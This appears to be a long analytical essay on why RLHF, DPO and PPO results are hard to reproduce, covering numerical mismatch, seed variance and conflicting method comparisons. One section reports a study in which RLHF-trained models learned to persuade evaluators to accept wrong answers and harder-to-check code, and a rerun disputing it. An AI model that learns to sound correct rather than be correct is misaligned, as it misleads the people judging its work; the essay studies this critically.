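Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, for the token. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the ratio is about 5% above 1 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.1% above 1 for a token with a probability of 0.99. The same numerical disagreement therefore changes the ratio much more for uncertain tokens.

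The measured disagreements were close to zero in an ordinary model, as expected from rounding. Most were also small in a mixture-of-experts model, but a few were extremely large. A slight difference can make the two programs send a token through different subnetworks, and the effect then spreads through the remaining layers. Other teams have linked this mismatch to unstable training and even collapse.

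The exact correction removes the error on average, but those few large ratios can dominate an update. Yu and colleagues calculated that, in a trained mixture-of-experts model, the upper limit on the error of the gradient estimate was more than 20 times higher with the exact correction than without it. Developers therefore cap the ratio, ignore tokens with extreme ratios, or reduce the disagreement. They can reduce it by using a number format with more digits, or by making the training program use the same subnetworks as the sampling program.

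Yu and colleagues propose a cap that is tighter for tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Of the corrections they compared, it had the best average score on five math tests with three mixture-of-experts models. But for very probable tokens, the cap became narrower than the rounding error in the stored probabilities, and without a safeguard the average score fell from 34.8 to 29.0.

These experiments used math problems with checkable answers. The mismatch arises before any response receives a reward, so RLHF should have it too if it uses separate programs. But the size of the effect on RLHF is unknown, and errors can build up much less over a 50-token summary than over many thousands of tokens of reasoning.

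### Gains smaller than the spread between seeds

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, but projects differ in which choices it controls. *WinDOM* (2026), on models that locate buttons and other items on a screen, describes these choices unusually clearly. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order and the random sampling of responses. Scores differed by at most 0.9 points across three runs, but all three started from the same checkpoint, so this range excludes any variation from supervised training. In the summarization rebuild, by contrast, the seed seems to have affected every stage.

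In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the five seeds affect only how the finished model samples its test answers. The error bars therefore show how much the scores vary with sampling, but not how much they would vary if someone trained the model again.

Several papers from 2026 repeated the training. *Learning Where It Matters* and *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* compare ways of training on preference pairs. Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* also uses preference pairs, but builds them from a model's own math answers. *The Illusion of Diversity* and *SD-Search* concern reinforcement learning on math and search questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses only supervised fine-tuning to teach models to reason in Greek. The table gives the differences in percentage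 points.

| Source | Training | Seeds | Difference between methods | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Where It Matters* | Preference pairs | 3 | 4.4 | 0.5 and 1.4 |
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | Preference pairs | 3 | 3.9 to 4.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Li, best DPO variant | Pairs of math answers | 5 | 4.1 | 0.6 and 2.3 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | RL on math | 3 | 2.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
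| *SD-Search* | RL on search questions | 5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised | 3 | Up to 6.3 | 4.4 |

A gain of 2 points can thus be convincing in one project and meaningless in another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of seeds per method:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference. This many seeds gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 2-point difference, the formula gives about 2 seeds if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 28 if it is 2.3, and 102 if it is 4.4. *What Broke & Why* has a similar rule for reinforcement learning, in which 16 seeds are enough to detect a 5-point gap.

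Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five new datasets to improve their scores before they tested how much the random seed alone changed them. Three runs of one configuration, differing only in seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method that they had been trying to explain. They estimate that confirming their largest effect would have taken about 11 seeds per method, more than they could run.

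Those three scores look more like the result of an occasional failed run than ordinary scatter, much as in the 1-billion-parameter summarization runs. If a third of runs fail, two single runs of the same recipe will differ widely 44% of the time. Three runs with different seeds will all succeed 30% of the time, and the failure will go unnoticed. In such cases the share of failed runs is more informative than an average score.

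A few seeds also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. In Li's main comparison, DPO had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three seeds. In his comparison of DPO variants, which used the same model size and test, it was 2.3 points over five seeds. Even if scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation with three seeds runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

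Li trained the original DPO and 19 variants with five seeds each, and no variant was significantly better than the original. The best scored 4.1 points higher, which was not significant after correcting for the number of variants tested. Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains, but the evidence is too weak to support this, because with a spread of 2.3 points, a variant would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach significance. The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

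Li also found an error that hid the variation. The software did not pass the seed to the part that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds were identical. He corrected this and repeated some of the experiments, but several results still have a listed spread of exactly 0.0. These include the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, where SimPO came first with 85.8% and DPO second with 83.9%. That 2-point lead may in effect be based on a single run of each method.

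Comparing two methods on the same seeds helps, because they then share some of the random variation. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the gains at the smaller model size were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which varied less than either method's own scores. An overall average can also hide instability. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, compares two training runs that used KTO, a preference-training method related to DPO. The runs differed by 2.5 points overall (47.8% and 50.3%), but by 6.5 points on questions with four events (35.0% and 41.5%).

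In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reasonably attribute small drops in accuracy to ordinary randomness in training. Researchers should treat gains of the same size the same way. The paper's main result is much larger. Compared with GRPO, the method shortened answers by 35% for one model and 49% for another, while average accuracy changed by 0.4 points or less.

None of these papers repeats the full process of collecting human labels, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning. The four seeds of the summarization rebuild come closer, but they all used the same labels, so they can't show how the results would differ if other people had done the labeling.

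### How far the remedies go

Open code removes most of the guesswork from reimplementing a method. Huang and colleagues also released their checkpoints and training logs, including those of the failed runs, so other researchers can examine a collapse without repeating it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), on DPO with newly generated responses, adds the judge's exact prompts, the settings and the seeds. The 2019 project shows that researchers also need to preserve the data and a record of the software and hardware. Routines that give identical results on every run help developers find bugs, but they don't show whether another seed would lead to the same conclusion.

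Running more seeds makes it easier to tell a real difference from random variation, but few teams can afford to do this for large models. Reducing the variation is sometimes cheaper. *What Broke & Why* describes an experiment in which training with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of seeds needed to support the same claim from 56 to about 7. A result from the compressed setup may not hold for the ordinary one, so it still needs to be checked there.

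A fixed evaluation matters because the scoring method can greatly change a model's result. One of Li's untrained models scored 10.7% on grade-school math when the scoring program accepted only answers in the required format, and 62.9% when it searched the text more flexibly, so two teams could report scores 52 points apart for the same model. The low-scoring Greek run had a related problem, with 41% of its answers missing the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two seeds. Larger test sets reduce the error from the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs, which was about twice as large as that error in the Greek project.

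Simpler methods leave fewer details to get wrong. With GRPO, for example, developers don't have to choose how to start, train or clip a value model. Using a single learning rate, as Huang and colleagues did, also leaves less to get wrong. But simpler training doesn't always give more consistent results. *SD-Search* describes supervised training as usually less variable than reinforcement learning, yet the supervised Greek runs had the largest spread in the table. In Li's experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, a version of GRPO had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three seeds, about the same as supervised training. The standard deviation for SimPO was 1.8 points, even though SimPO needs no sampling during training and no reference model.

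## Published findings that changed when the training was repeated

Some published results conflict for reasons other than seeds and rounding. In one well-known case, a second team reproduced the original result with the original code, then discovered that the model had never been given most of the text it was answering questions about. In another, several teams have compared PPO with DPO and disagree about whether PPO is better and, if so, by how much.

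### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

When people reward answers that seem correct, a model can earn the reward by being right or by sounding right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these RLHF encourages when mistakes are hard to spot. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, with special prompts, data or rewards. This team asked whether "standard, innocuous practices" have the same effect, so the relevance of its findings depends on how ordinary its training was.

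In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other learned from general chat preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. In a second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly checked code with a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between the reward and a person's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

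Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. The table gives their results before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
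| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so approval rose because people accepted more wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people don't account for the result. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on answers from before the training.

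As a control, the team trained models on correctness itself. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not PPO itself, made the models more misleading.

### A rerun with the missing text restored

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) began as an attempt to build on this work. They ran the code for the questions with the general reward model and, as in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell. But in each run the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The supervised model that training started from already chose B 88.5% of the time.

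The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story.

These figures leave very little room for honest improvement. If the model answers the 13% of questions that it can answer and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 57%. It started at about 52%. (The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, because the wording of a question sometimes gives the answer away.)

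Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters because they needed a model that can read longer texts. They also asked it to reason before answering instead of afterward, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but put the gaps in the text back.

| Model and prompts | Story available in training | Accuracy |
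|---|---|---|
| Original | Opening for the policy, nothing for the reward model | Slipped from about 52% to 50% |
| New | Full story for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| New | Same gaps as in the original | Stayed close to chance |

With the full story, accuracy rose along with the reward, the opposite of the original result. The team concludes that the missing text was the only cause of the original pattern, but the last row of the table doesn't support this. With the gaps restored, accuracy was much lower than with the full story, but it no longer declined during training. So the new model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline, and the team did not test those two changes separately.

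A model that learned to sound convincing without learning to be right would also show a rising reward and near-chance accuracy, so the last row doesn't rule out a problem with the original setup. The first team found a similar pattern with people, whose approval rose while correctness stayed flat. The rerun didn't include a human study, which would be needed to show whether people would accept more of this model's wrong answers.

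The retraining also covered only one of the three setups. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check. They did not retrain the programming model. Each of their question-answering runs had already taken about three days on eight A100 GPUs.

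The original team replied that the limited information was deliberate and realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They added that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text, and that training software often shortens long inputs. Chandna and colleagues responded that those earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Judges are often hurried, but a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to withhold the passage from the model that must answer. Even the reward model is an imperfect match for the evaluators in the human study, because they had the passage. A reader of the paper could hardly have noticed any of this. An appendix table lists the inputs without a passage, but it does so even for the policy, which received the passage's opening.

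Neither team disputes that training on human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead. The human study still shows that training with a reward that can't detect errors may make a model's errors more convincing. No one has measured how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually receives the text in question as input.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of labeled pairs, so it needs no value model or sampling and avoids many of the mistakes that can spoil a PPO run. But it learns from the same labels, and if labelers favor long answers, it learns to favor them too.

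DPO may be more vulnerable to bad labels than methods that train a separate reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the lack of a reward model to smooth out the noise. This is plausible because a reward model can average over many labels before policy training begins, while DPO applies each label directly to the text it came with. However, DPO's implied scores also average over similar pairs. Settling the question would require training with both methods on the same corrupted labels, which the main comparisons below did not do.

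Giving up sampling has its own cost. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that DPO's loss allows every solution that PPO can reach and some that it can't. In a version of their example, the starting model writes a courteous email half the time, a curt one half the time, and never writes nonsense. The only label prefers courteous to curt. If $a$ and $b$ are the new probabilities of the courteous and curt emails, the loss is

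$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero. A policy that writes the courteous email 10% of the time and nonsense 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the courteous email. PPO can't arrive at the first policy, because the KL penalty on a response that the starting model never writes is infinite.

Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the penalty is finite, and a reward model that overrates nonsense can still outweigh it. The example also shows only which solutions DPO's loss permits, and training may not reach them. But it explains why DPO might do badly when the responses in its training pairs differ from what the policy would generate.

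One remedy is to have the policy generate new pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online training, in which the model that generates the responses periodically receives the latest weights. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO similarly uses a reward model to label new responses. Both methods restore parts of the training process that DPO was supposed to remove, so "DPO" may refer to quite different methods in papers that compare it with PPO.

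### Why comparisons of PPO and DPO disagree

Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in every test. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same labeled data and found PPO ahead by an average of only 0.7 points. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), PPO's average score was higher than DPO's with SmolLM-3B (4.94 vs. 4.70), lower with Llama-3.2-3B (6.23 vs. 6.45), and about equal with a third model (7.37 vs. 7.39).

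Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on a safety dataset whose labels favor the more helpful response if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table shows how altering the training data changed the results. The first three changes to DPO are cumulative.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
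| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| With extra supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO with the extra supervised training | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The same algorithm produced between 55% and nearly 100% safe answers. The fall in helpfulness in the fifth row is unsurprising, because only the pairs with two safe responses were labeled for helpfulness. The team used the DPO version from that row in its main comparison. The previous version was more helpful than plain PPO but far less safe. PPO still has the best combination of helpfulness and safety, so the data explain how large its lead is better than they explain why it leads at all.

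Ivison and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across their five datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0, a spread of 6.3 points and nine times the average gap between DPO and PPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites their paper, among others, as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO. But PPO's scores ranged from 55.9 to 62.2, also a spread of 6.3 points, so this comparison doesn't show a difference in sensitivity.

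Tuning can change which method scores higher. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO solved 18.0% of introductory programming problems within five attempts, compared with 38.6% for the model it started from. Standardizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2% with the same 34-billion-parameter model, so it outperformed the first version of PPO by a wide margin but not the later ones. On Anthropic's dialogues, the same three changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

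Other teams have had similar trouble with PPO. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that policies collapsed when the software stored numbers with low precision, because the value model fit poorly. Overconfident reward models also led the policy to repeat high-scoring tokens. The researchers switched to full precision and trained three versions of the reward model for their PPO baseline.

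DPO also needs tuning, although people often choose it for its simplicity. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. That gap was larger than DPO's whole improvement over the supervised model, which was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point.

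Settings that worked well for one model size or dataset did not reliably work well for another. Validation loss, which is usually used to choose settings, was a poor guide. The settings with the lowest loss had chat scores that were, on average, 62% of the way from the best to the worst. These results matter for the 0.7-point gap because Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot runs on only two of their five datasets.

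PPO's results also depend on choices that DPO doesn't require. Ivison and colleagues' best DPO model averaged 61.0, and PPO on the same data averaged 62.2. With a reward model trained on a broader mix of data and extra math and coding prompts, PPO fell to 60.9, even though that reward model scored far higher on RewardBench (79.8 compared with 61.0). With Llama 3, PPO with a large reward model scored 65.8 and DPO scored 64.1, but PPO dropped to 58.9 when the prompts changed. Ivison and colleagues write that DPO beat PPO with Llama 3, apparently by mistake, since their table shows PPO ahead in both runs with the original prompts.

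Whether PPO or DPO comes out ahead also depends on the test. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Ivison and colleagues found the two methods practically tied across a broad set of benchmarks, at 57.9 for PPO and 57.8 for DPO. Xu and colleagues trained on the same dataset, and PPO won by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, when GPT-4 judged the answers. The two studies differed in base models and settings as well as in what they measured. Ivison and colleagues also found PPO ahead by an average of 3.4 points on the AI-judged AlpacaEval 2, and DPO ahead by 2.5 points on truthfulness. Mahadik and colleagues found a similar split within DPO, where the best learning rate for fixed benchmarks was five times the best rate for chat at 4 billion parameters.

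PPO's largest leads come from tasks with checkable answers. On difficult competition problems, Xu and colleagues' PPO model solved 22.4%, compared with 15.2% for the supervised model and 0% for the DPO model, which had begun to write meaningless code. PPO's reward came from running tests, and DPO's pairs came from correct and incorrect programs, so neither method used human preferences. In Li's experiments with math answers, a version of GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. These results are good evidence for reinforcement learning when the reward is reliable, but much weaker evidence for using it with labels from people who disagree.

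### What to check before trusting an RLHF result

Reading a few complete training examples can reveal problems that average scores don't. In the question-answering experiment, one example would have shown that the story broke off after about a page and that the reward model was scoring an argument about a story that was missing from its input. Authors can publish the exact text that the policy, the reward model and the final judge each receive, along with the share of inputs that the software truncated.

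Simple counts of the outputs are nearly as useful. A model that answers B to almost every question can't be using the question, whatever its accuracy. The length of the answers and the share that never finish also matter, because either can change the reward without changing the quality. An accuracy figure also needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. A score of 50% is far below the ceiling if a well-informed model could reach 95%, but close to it if the missing text limits the score to 57%.

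A comparison of training methods should include the starting model's score, because a method that finishes below it may have had a failed run. In the 2026 comparison of SmolLM and Llama models, ORPO, a method related to DPO, tied with DPO on SmolLM but scored 2.12 on Llama, where the starting model scored 6.33. The low Llama score looks more like the result of a bad setting than a general weakness of ORPO.

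It also helps to know how many settings the researchers tried for each method, and whether they used the test scores to choose among them. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring of the ten will score about 0.8 points more, on average, than a single run of an equally good method, which is more than PPO's average lead in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

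That lead was statistically significant, but the test treated the five datasets as the sample, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with new seeds. PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points on safety came from a 12.1-point lead on the Chatbot Arena data. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind on average.

Failed replications need the same scrutiny. The rerun of the question-answering experiment changed the available text, the model and the prompts, and the team ran three of the eight possible combinations. An additional run using Llama 2, the original prompts and as much of each story as fits in 4,096 tokens would have come much closer to isolating the effect of the missing text.
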